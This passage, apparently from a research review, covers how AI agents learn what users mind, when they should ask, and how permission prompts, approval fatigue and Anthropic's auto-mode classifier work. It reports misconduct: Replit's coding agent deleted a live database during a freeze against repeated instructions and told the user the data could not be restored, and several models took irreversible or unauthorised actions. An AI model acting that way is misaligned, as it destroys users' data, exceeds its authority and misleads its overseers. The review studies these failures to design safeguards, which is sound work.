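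Together, the two questions have a 30% chance of saving the robot four moves, an average saving of 1.2 moves per trip. If the robot asks about the door first and stops after a refusal, it asks 1.5 questions on average. Asking is worthwhile for a single trip if the penalty per question is less than 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8 moves. An agent that looks only one question ahead would not ask if there were any penalty at all.

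The same problem arises when answers are noisy. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) studies an agent that sees its reward only if it accepts a fixed penalty c. One more observation seldom changes which option looks best, so an agent that looks only one step ahead gives it little or no value and stops observing too early.

Their remedy is to estimate how many observations in a row it would take to change the agent's mind. If this number is m, the agent pays when

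c · m < α · (expected loss from committing to the current best option now)

where α is a setting that the designer chooses. In simulations with prices of 2 and 50 over 10,000 rounds, this rule was never quite the best, but it coped with different prices more reliably than the others.

An agent can rarely plan for every possible series of observations. Even when each reward is either 0 or 1, it would have to consider on the order of n²ᴷ states of knowledge, where K is the number of options and n the number of rounds. With six options and 10,000 rounds, that is 10⁴⁸. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) instead search a sample of possible futures, treating what the agent knows as part of its state.

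### How many questions the agent can't avoid

Krueger and colleagues also describe how much the price of seeing rewards limits an agent in the worst case. In their basic problem, the agent chooses one of K options in each of n rounds, and the options have unknown average rewards. Its regret is what it loses compared with choosing the best option every time and never paying:

regret = E[Σ (μ\* − Rₜ + c · Qₜ)], summed over all rounds t

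Here μ\* is the average reward of the best option, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent pays to see that reward and 0 otherwise. Over n rounds, the worst-case regret grows as n^(1/2) when observations are free and as n^(2/3) when they have a cost. For a million rounds, that gives 1,000 and 10,000 respectively, ignoring constant factors.

A rough calculation shows where the larger exponent comes from. If two options differ by Δ, telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² observations. In the free version, each observation loses at most Δ in reward, when the agent tries the worse option, so the total loss is about 1/Δ. In the paid version, each observation carries a charge of c, so the total is about c/Δ². The agent could avoid this charge by choosing an option without observing, but it might then lose Δ in each of n rounds, or nΔ in total. The two losses are equal when Δ = (c/n)^(1/3).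 At that point the agent needs about (n/c)^(2/3) paid observations, or 10,000 in a million rounds if c is 1.

This worst case involves options that are almost equally good. Users often have clearer preferences, in which case a few answers are enough. If two routes are almost equally acceptable, the user may prefer that the agent just pick one.

Krueger and colleagues argue that the agent should ask questions for some number of rounds and then stop for good. If a question isn't worth its cost now, it won't be in the next round either, because the agent will have learned nothing new and will have one round fewer in which to use the answer. This argument assumes that the cost stays the same. If the user is in a meeting, a question about the unseen surface might cost 10 now and 2 in the evening. Waiting would then save 8 on the question, while taking the detour once in the meantime would lose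 1.67 on average.

Some rewards are never worth observing if each observation carries a penalty. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing the value of that position can't improve a player's moves. If all of a robot's routes cross the same hallway, asking whether the user minds footprints there won't help it choose a route, though it may help it decide whether to go at all. In an environment with a long corridor that forks at the end, agents that estimated the value of each observation did better because they didn't observe rewards in the corridor. In a plain chain of states, these agents earned more reward than the others, but the penalties for their observations left them worse off overall. Agents that never observed rewards did remarkably well there when the penalty was high.

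The estimate could also lead an agent to ask the same question repeatedly. Under one of the rules, the agent observes the reward of an action k · E · VoI / c times, where E is the number of attempts left and k is a setting. With a VoI of 1.67, a hundred trips left, a price c of 2 and k = 1, this gives 83 observations. That many may make sense for a noisy medical test, but not for a question to someone who will give the same answer each time.

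The model also assumes that answers arrive immediately and concern only what the agent is doing at that moment, so the agent has to stain a carpet to find out that the user minds.

### When some mistakes are irreparable

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must choose between two unfamiliar actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, so it needs outside help.

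Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, whose result on mentors came up earlier, analyse how often such an agent has to ask. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in situation x, provided none has happened yet. The agent never sees the payoffs. Its regret is

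regret = Π μ(x, mentor's action) − Π μ(x, agent's action)

where each product runs over all T steps and gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

In these terms, the earlier result is that the worst-case expected regret approaches 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, even when the mentor is always safe. In the proof, situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into sections that each have their own correct action. The agent can't use an answer from one section to infer the correct action in another, so it has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked.

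Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but the risks accumulate. Suppose an agent can ask 1,000 questions over a million steps, which are divided into 10,000 sections. A wrong guess is most dangerous in the middle of a section, where it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. At least 9,000 sections get no answer, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

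The agent can do much better under three assumptions:

- **The mentor's behaviour is learnable.** The agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and the set is simple enough. Formally, it must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, or a finite *VC dimension* if the situations are also spread out rather than concentrated on a few difficult cases. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of behaviour the policies can produce.
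- **Answers carry over to similar situations.** If the mentor would take action m(x) in situation x, then |μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for some constant L. Using the mentor's answer from x′ therefore adds little risk if x′ is close to x. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*.
- **The agent recognises unfamiliar situations.** It can measure how far the current situation is from those it has asked about.

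The agent sometimes asks at random to learn which policy fits the mentor. It also asks whenever no answer from a similar enough situation supports the action it is considering. If n numbers describe a situation, the number of questions the 2025 version needs grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The agent's total extra risk of catastrophe over the mentor's shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), up to a logarithmic factor. The paper also extends the result to MDPs, where the agent must also earn reward, and the agent's average shortfall against the mentor goes to zero.

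With n = 1 and a million steps, the bound allows about 32,000 questions if all constants are 1, compared with 100,000 in the 2024 version. But the exponent approaches 1 as n grows, so the agent may ask on 3% of steps with n = 1, 53% with n = 10 and 93% with n = 100. The bound on the extra risk falls just as slowly. These are upper limits, and an agent might need fewer questions in practice, but the bound barely limits the questions when it takes a hundred numbers to describe someone's house. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent data before it starts could reduce the number of questions considerably.

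The impossibility result applies if the mentor is not learnable. Avoiding catastrophe is also impossible without local generalization, even if the mentor's policy comes from a simple set and the situations are well spread out. If the agent mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, it acts when it should have asked. Detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still a major open problem, and Plaut and colleagues do not consider their algorithm ready for practical use. They also assume that the mentor is always available, and they limit how often the agent asks without assigning a penalty to each question.

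These bounds apply to agents that keep meeting situations nobody has listed. An agent with a complete list of features avoids them. If there are 14 carpets and the user's answers don't change, it never needs to ask more than 14 questions.

### What people say they would put up with

Finding out whether users would tolerate this much asking requires surveys and field studies. Saisubramanian's *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* describes a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Of 500 people who filled in a screening questionnaire, 300 were invited to the main survey, which produced 183 valid responses about each of two systems. The systems were a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor and a self-driving car that drives fast through potholes or brakes hard at stop signs.

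The survey asked whether people would tolerate such side effects, how these would affect their trust, whether they would help the system reduce them, and whether they would accept worse performance, such as a longer route. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) gives detailed figures from what appears to be the same survey, although it counts 180 valid responses instead of 183:

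| Response | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.7% | 87.8% (potholes), 57.2% (hard braking) |
| Average tolerance, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Trust unaffected | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Trust may suffer if the system doesn't improve | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| Would help by installing something | 74.5% | 92.5% |

The last row refers to a protective sheet for the robot and a pothole sensor for the car. Of those willing to install the sheet, 64.4% would pay $10 for it, or about 48% of all respondents. Tolerance depended on the side effect, with far fewer people accepting hard braking than a bumpy ride. The trust figures are a reason for builders to ask at least some questions, because a third or more of respondents expected the system to improve over time.

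Saisubramanian reports that respondents were also willing to give feedback, which the slides describe as the simplest way to help. They would generally accept longer routes too, especially for the car, perhaps because drivers already take detours to avoid bad roads.

These answers are weak evidence about how people would behave after a month with a robot that asks questions. The respondents were judging systems they didn't own, and saying in a survey that they would help took no effort. The main survey also included only people over 30, whom the researchers considered less likely to game it. In the same paper's simulations, the agent that learned from feedback could use 500 pieces of it. Even three questions a day would come to 84 in four weeks, and the survey can't show whether people would give the last question as much attention as the first.

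A field study could record how many questions people answer each week, how long each answer takes, and how often they later regret one. The closest existing record comes from coding agents, whose users approve or refuse actions as part of their daily work.

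## Permission prompts and clarifying questions in language-model agents

A coding agent works through a command line, which gives it access to every file, account and server the user can reach. Unlike the household robot, it has no list of the features that could change, and it has no exact model of what its actions do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a command that runs a project's setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

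The methods that prove a plan safe need both the list and the model, so they don't apply to language-model agents. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, add that such an agent may act differently from one run to the next because its surroundings change as it works, even if the language model always gives the same output for the same input. They mention harms ranging from overwritten family photos to a leaked credit card number.

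A language model has broad knowledge of what actions do and what people usually mind, so nobody needs to tell it that people want to keep their photos. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 read the descriptions of 100 software tools and agreed with human annotators about the main thing a tool does, such as deleting or spending, in 90% of cases.

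But an agent can know about a harm and still cause it. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that work through a series of screens and then confirm a final step, which in some tasks is harmful. The researchers paused the agents just before they confirmed and asked whether to submit or stop. The agents answered "stop" in 29–45% of the harmful tasks when the fact that made the step harmful was on the current page, but in only 2–14% when they had read it several steps earlier, in the email with the request.

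### Two ways of asking

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "clean up the old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in a project, and some exist only on the user's computer while others are on a shared server. The agent might ask a *clarifying question* about what the user wants, such as "Do you mean only the branches on your computer, or the shared ones too?" Or it might start without asking, and a *permission prompt* would show the user the command for approval before the agent deletes a shared branch. The model decides whether to ask a clarifying question, while the software around the model usually issues the permission prompts.

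If the user read the prompt, approving it shows that they accept deleting this shared branch now, but gives little evidence about whether they would accept deleting the next one. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the user might object to deleting this branch, to the timing, or to deleting any shared branch. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend letting users reject a single action without rejecting the whole approach, or reject the approach without rejecting the action.

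The answer to the clarifying question covers all the branches at once, and the agent gets it before doing any work. But the agent still has to decide which commands fit the answer. A user who says "the shared ones too" also may not have thought of a colleague's unfinished work on one of those branches. A permission prompt that names the branch gives the user a chance to remember that work.

### Whether models ask when they should

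An agent that is unsure what the user wants doesn't always need to ask. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that it act if one action is acceptable under every preference the user might have, and ask if each possible preference can be met but no single action suits them all. If the request is impossible, the agent should suggest the smallest permitted change to the constraints. The first two rules follow the same logic as the search for relevant features.

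Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested whether agents notice that they need to ask. In one of 16 tasks, a user wants to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations have that name. The agent can search, open records and cancel, and it can't undo a cancellation. The researchers varied what the search returned and measured how often the agent went ahead:

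| What the search returns | 36 earlier models | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The earlier models often cancelled the reservation they could see, even though the count showed there was another. The newer ones (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) always opened the second record and then never cancelled. They still cancelled when they had no sign of a second reservation, but no model could do better there. If everything an agent can look up is the same whether there are one or two matches, it will act equally often in both cases, so the remedy is a better search tool.

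Zhao and colleagues also tried this in a standard customer-service benchmark, where they added a second customer with the same name and zip code. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the search also required the customer's street and returned an account only if it matched, the agents completed almost as many tasks as they did without the second customer. This safeguard depends on the user knowing the street and telling the truth.

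What the user says can make an agent either more or less careful. In another set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete a folder or other container that turned out to hold one item. Models that reliably deleted the container when it was empty went ahead 67% of the time when the user said nothing about the contents, but only 28% when the user wrongly said it was empty, because the claim gave them something to check. With the reservations, however, when the search counted two, the user saying "there is only one" raised the rate of going ahead from 65% to 78%.

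Earlier models were also no more cautious when an action would change something. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting records, means it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On the tasks where they should have held back, the models did so correctly 58.5% of the time when acting would have changed something and 61.8% when they only had to report information.

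Some of the models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When a problem appeared only during the task, the model had seen it in a tool's output before 74% of the failures. The *SEAM* agents failed in a similar way. All 17 models are older than the newer ones in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do.

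In software tasks, *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. Encouraging models to ask can lead to unnecessary questions. According to *CONTRA* (2026), models that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions, while a method that writes several programs and asks about their differences asks many unnecessary ones. CONTRA filters out unnecessary questions and struck the best balance between these two problems for all four models it was tested with. Even a necessary question is wasted if the user can't answer it, an issue *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines.

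In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents ask questions when their instructions require it. They adapted 100 real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000, and had a language model play the client. The agent could ask unlimited questions before it began programming, but none afterwards. GPT-6 Astra did best. It scored 87.5% on about five questions per job about what the client wanted, which is roughly 0.6 wrong answers per job, and its software passed every test in 67% of the jobs. These errors concern the product rather than side effects, but an agent that asks about side effects could misunderstand the answers in the same way.

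### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes at the time. He says in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) that he told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to do this. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but Replit's rollback function worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

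A clarifying question would not have helped, because Lemkin had already told the agent not to proceed without approval. The agent ignored that instruction, so it might also have ignored an instruction to ask more questions.

A permission prompt enforced by Replit's software could have prevented the deletion, because the command would have had to wait for Lemkin's approval. He would probably have refused any change during a freeze, but on an ordinary day a prompt such as "Reset the database?" might not have alarmed him. SaaStr wrote afterwards that it had never expected the versions of its app to share a database, so Lemkin might have thought he was clearing test data. To warn him, the prompt would have needed to state that the command would erase the live customer records.

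Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its restore function and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now reads live data through a read-only copy. This setup protects the data even if the agent ignores its instructions or the user approves prompts without reading them.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users approve 93% of these prompts, and gave a more recent figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

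A high approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests are fine, or that people have stopped reading them, which psychologists call *habituation*. We can't tell which from the approval rate alone. Suppose one user reads every prompt and refuses the 3% that deserve it. For a second user, 12% of the requests deserve refusal, but this user reads only one prompt in four and approves the rest unread. Both users approve 97% of requests, but the second lets through three quarters of the bad ones.

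Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that they are willing to say no, but approving a plan isn't fairly comparable to approving a single command. People may reject a plan because they want a better one, and most single commands within a good plan are unobjectionable.

A more direct test is to show people a request they clearly should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

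This is strong evidence that many people don't read prompts carefully, and the decline is consistent with habituation. The exact numbers may not apply to ordinary users, because the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, people who click through prompts quickly may be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50.

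Reviewers of AI-written code show a similar trend over a longer period. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, compared each reviewer's early and late decisions on code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. Yu and colleagues think that habituation under a growing workload fits these two changes better than improved code does, though improved code could explain the rise in approvals. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period.

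In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. Fewer than half believed they read requests carefully. Users had let the agent act without prompts in 80 of the 290 incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected.

Users who let an agent act without asking don't always supervise it less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each command. That can work for changes they can undo, but not for an irreversible command that runs before they interrupt.

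### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic's *auto mode* replaces most prompts with an automated check. An action can go through three stages:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has always allowed through a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review them through version control.
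3. A classifier, itself a language model, checks everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it decides to block the action, it considers the same information again, reasoning step by step. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something harmful. It doesn't receive tool outputs either, because a web page or file could contain instructions planted by an attacker.

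The classifier compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user has authorised. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. This resembles treating unknown features as locked, but the rules describe broad kinds of harm, such as destroying data or affecting other people's work, rather than listing every feature.

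When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. So most of the time, the agent tries a different approach without telling the user.

In Anthropic's original tests, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions. Adding the second check reduced this to 0.4%, but the classifier then let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone. With so few cases, the true rate with both checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

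In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history, or treated approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. It recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, and says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully.

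Few people do, judging by the study with paid testers. The classifier blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. The commands were clearly dangerous, though, which makes them easier to judge than cases that depend on what the user meant by "clean up".

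Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

Outside researchers have studied cases where consent is unclear. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tests the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches, each with a known set of permitted targets. As its title indicates, the checkers do better when the scope of the user's permission is explicit. A clarifying question at the start could therefore help the checker as well as the agent.

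Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan in later versions. Many users now mainly decide how much to delegate to the classifier rather than whether to approve a command.

### What to put in a prompt, and when to show it

A simple rule is for an agent to ask before doing anything irreversible. Users' priorities partly match this rule. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. But 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. An agent that reads a bank statement changes nothing on the computer, but leaked information can't be taken back.

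Severity matters as well as reversibility. Deleting a temporary file is irreversible but hardly worth a prompt. Taking a shop's website offline for an hour is easy to reverse, but the owner would want to know first. A designer can combine the two by estimating how bad the outcome would be after the user has done what they can to repair it.

An undo function doesn't help users who don't know there is something to undo. When Zhao and colleagues tested 13 of the earlier models with a reversible action, the models that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 models that acted when the search had counted a second match, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs. An agent that relies on reversibility should report what it did while the user can still reverse it.

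#### One action or a whole plan

An agent can also ask less often if the user approves a plan or checks progress at intervals. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a model that schedules these checks to minimise the total time spent on checking, finding mistakes and redoing work. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5% of its steps. Over 30 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is 79%, and a user who checks only at the end may have to redo all 30. If the user checks every ten steps, they have to redo at most ten steps after a mistake.

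In a study with 48 people, 81% preferred checks during the task to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time with checks along the way. But the scheduling model only works if the user can correct a mistake and have the agent redo the work. If a side effect can't be repaired, the agent has to check before acting, even if the schedule puts the check later. Approving a plan can also fail to prevent such a side effect if the plan says "tidy the database" and the agent only later decides that this means deleting a table.

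#### Showing the consequence

Permission prompts usually show a command without explaining what it will do. Zhong and colleagues found 31 incidents in which uninformative prompts played a part. Yan's study instead used prompts that described each action in plain language, including any amount of money, recipient or data involved. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Those who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. However, the two studies differed in their participants, actions and number of prompts.

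Even a clear description doesn't establish what the user wants. Of the participants who saw every action, 88% let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 35% let it read private messages. Some may have welcomed the extra help. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, whether or not the participant minded it, so an approval wasn't necessarily a mistake.

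Writing the descriptions automatically is also difficult. When Yan simulated a rule that an agent must never take a certain kind of action, the language model's labels let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because most of the model's wrong labels had high confidence.

#### How long and how widely to remember an answer

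A user who approves a command may mean to allow it once, for the current task, or from now on, and may mean only that exact command or anything like it. Many tools offer a "don't ask again" option, and users can easily agree to more than they intend. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had created rules allowing certain shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which practically allows everything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules.

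Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, so they don't justify a broad rule. Even a considered permission can go out of date. Yan cites *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 permission systems, among other work on rules that don't fit later situations. Conleash, one of the systems Yan describes, reuses an approval only for the same tool and within set limits on how the agent uses it. For example, permission to delete files in one folder would not extend to another.

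Users could instead write general rules in advance. In Yan's study, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but after subtracting the time spent setting them up, the time saved was too small to be certain.

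These participants also let the assistant carry out 60% of the actions that went beyond its task, compared with 40% among participants who decided on each action individually. Of the 148 unwanted actions it carried out, rules set to "allow" let through only 15, and the participants approved the other 133 when prompted. Yan's experiment doesn't show why. People may have felt protected by the rules they had set and looked less closely at the prompts. Yan also recruited some of this group later than the others, so the groups may have differed from the start.

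A mistaken approval is more dangerous than a mistaken refusal, so a cautious agent could apply refusals broadly and approvals narrowly. An approval could cover one kind of action on one set of files and expire when the task ends. A freeze like Lemkin's would cover every change until the user lifted it, and the software would have to enforce it.

People also differ in how often they want an agent to check with them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PrefIx*, found that agents that adapted to such preferences scored 7.6% higher on user experience, but the users were simulated and language models did the scoring. An agent could also predict which permissions a user would grant, if what it has learned from past answers holds in new situations.

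## Testing whether learned preferences hold in new situations

Suppose a user has told the household robot not to push a box over the living-room rug. The robot can't ask again whenever something is slightly different, so it has to apply this answer to situations the user never mentioned. It might carry the answer over to:

- *New states of the same task.* The robot reaches the rug from a direction it hasn't tried before.
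- *New objects and places.* There is a bath mat upstairs, or the user moves to another house.
- *New tasks.* The robot has to vacuum the rug, or carry a plant across it.
- *Other people or later times.* A housemate gives the order, or the user replaces the rug with an expensive one.

Most tests of learned penalties cover only new states of the same task. Good results there are weak evidence about the rest.

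### New squares with familiar features

In the box-pushing tests by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the agent predicted penalties from only the surface type and whether it was pushing the box. These two features fully determine the true penalty, so an unseen square nearly always had a combination of features that the agent had already met. The simulations in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* also test a model on unseen states of the task it was trained on.

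Saisubramanian and colleagues then removed the features that indicated side effects. The box-pushing agent could no longer observe the surface type, only whether it was pushing the box. The driving agent could no longer observe puddles or pedestrians, only its own speed. This handicap is realistic because neither task requires the missing information. Without these features, the agents failed to learn what to avoid, whether from people or by exploring.

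Suppose 20 of 100 squares are rug, and pushing the box over a rug square has a penalty of 10. An agent that knows the surface type learns to predict 10 on the rug and 0 elsewhere. An agent that doesn't know it gets contradictory answers about what looks like the same action, so it predicts the average, which is 2, on every square. Because the predicted penalty is the same everywhere, the agent takes the shortest route, which crosses the rug. More feedback doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more certain that the penalty is 2.

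Contradictory feedback is at least a warning sign. If a user approves an action in one place and rejects what looks like the same action in another, either the user made a mistake or the agent's description of the world is missing something.

Having the right features isn't always enough for a new object. In the box-pushing task, each surface has a number: 1 for the surface with the severe side effect, 2 for the mild one and 3 for bare floor. The agent's model, a random forest, divides such numbers into ranges. If someone lays a silk carpet and gives it the number 4, the forest groups it with bare floor and predicts no penalty. If the silk carpet gets the number 0, the forest predicts 10. Neither prediction has anything to do with silk. (Inverse reward design would leave the robot uncertain about a surface it had never seen.)

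Yan tested how well a language model labels new software tools, using 20 tools to refine the model's instructions and 100 others to test it. The model's labels for what a tool does exactly matched the human annotators' labels for 69 of the 100 new tools. They matched for 87 of all 120 tools, which implies 18 of the first 20, or 90%. Some of the gap may be chance because the first group was so small. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, its action labels for five of them varied between runs.

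### Accurate predictions from the wrong feature

An agent can predict a user's preferences well and still behave badly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* with three simulated robot arms. One had to reach a target, another to feed a person with a spoon, and the third to scratch an itch on a person's arm.

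Each task had a known true reward. The researchers recorded trained robots with varying amounts of random movement mixed in, and used the true reward to decide which recording in each pair was better. They trained a neural network on all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 recordings and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other recordings. Finally, a new robot practised for a million steps to maximize the learned reward, and another did the same with the true reward.

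| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the learned reward gave the robot that performed poorly a score of 277 and the one that performed well only 124. The first robot was doing what the learned reward encouraged, so too little practice alone does not explain the robots' poor performance.

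In most feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned that a lower *signed* difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's is better, when it should have learned that a shorter distance is better. The signed difference is +10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and −10 when it is 10 cm behind. Both rules rank the recordings in the same order as long as the spoon stays in front of the face, but a robot that maximises the learned reward moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

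*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a similar example from the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin. A household robot could make the same mistake if all the rugs in its first home were in the living room. It might learn to avoid the living room and then push a box over the hallway rug in its next home.

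The task, place and source of preferences stayed the same throughout the feeding experiment, so this was a failure to generalise to new states. The usual test missed it because its recordings came from the same kind of behaviour as the training recordings. A robot that plans with a learned reward looks for states with high scores, and some states score highly only because the reward is wrong there.

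In another version of the missing-feature experiment, Tien and colleagues hid the pieces of food on the spoon from the network, and the feeding robot's success fell from 97% to 4%. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same limited view but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. An agent may therefore observe enough to do its task well but too little to learn what the user minds.

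The researchers also couldn't have found the best network by picking the most accurate one. When they added mistakes and other noise to the preferences, networks with 99.5% accuracy on validation data sometimes produced worse behaviour than networks with 98.5%. The networks were small, but making them larger didn't reliably help. All the preferences were computer-generated and concerned how well the robot did its task, so we don't know how large this problem would be for preferences about side effects or preferences from real users.

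### Predicting what a user will permit

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict permissions directly. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, they asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 requests to share data with a tool, such as passport details with a travel-booking service. Five requests included data that the task didn't need. Participants could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never".

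The researchers then built a predictor that combined two models. One, OpenAI's o3-mini language model, received the user's earlier decisions, age, education and attitudes to privacy. The other made suggestions based on users who had given similar answers, and passed the most confident ones to o3-mini.

They tested the predictor on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants (5,244 permissions and 2,319 refusals). It was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a predictor that always permitted requests. It wrongly permitted 15.2% of the requests users had refused, or about 350, and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they had allowed, or about 780. When it decided only the cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these made up 25.9% of the requests, and the user would have to decide the rest.

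With no record of a user's earlier decisions, the predictor was 66.9% accurate, slightly worse than always predicting yes. But it identified about 69% of the refusals, while always predicting yes identifies none. With the user's decisions on one to four earlier queries, accuracy rose to 77.7%, so asking a few questions at the start can help a lot.

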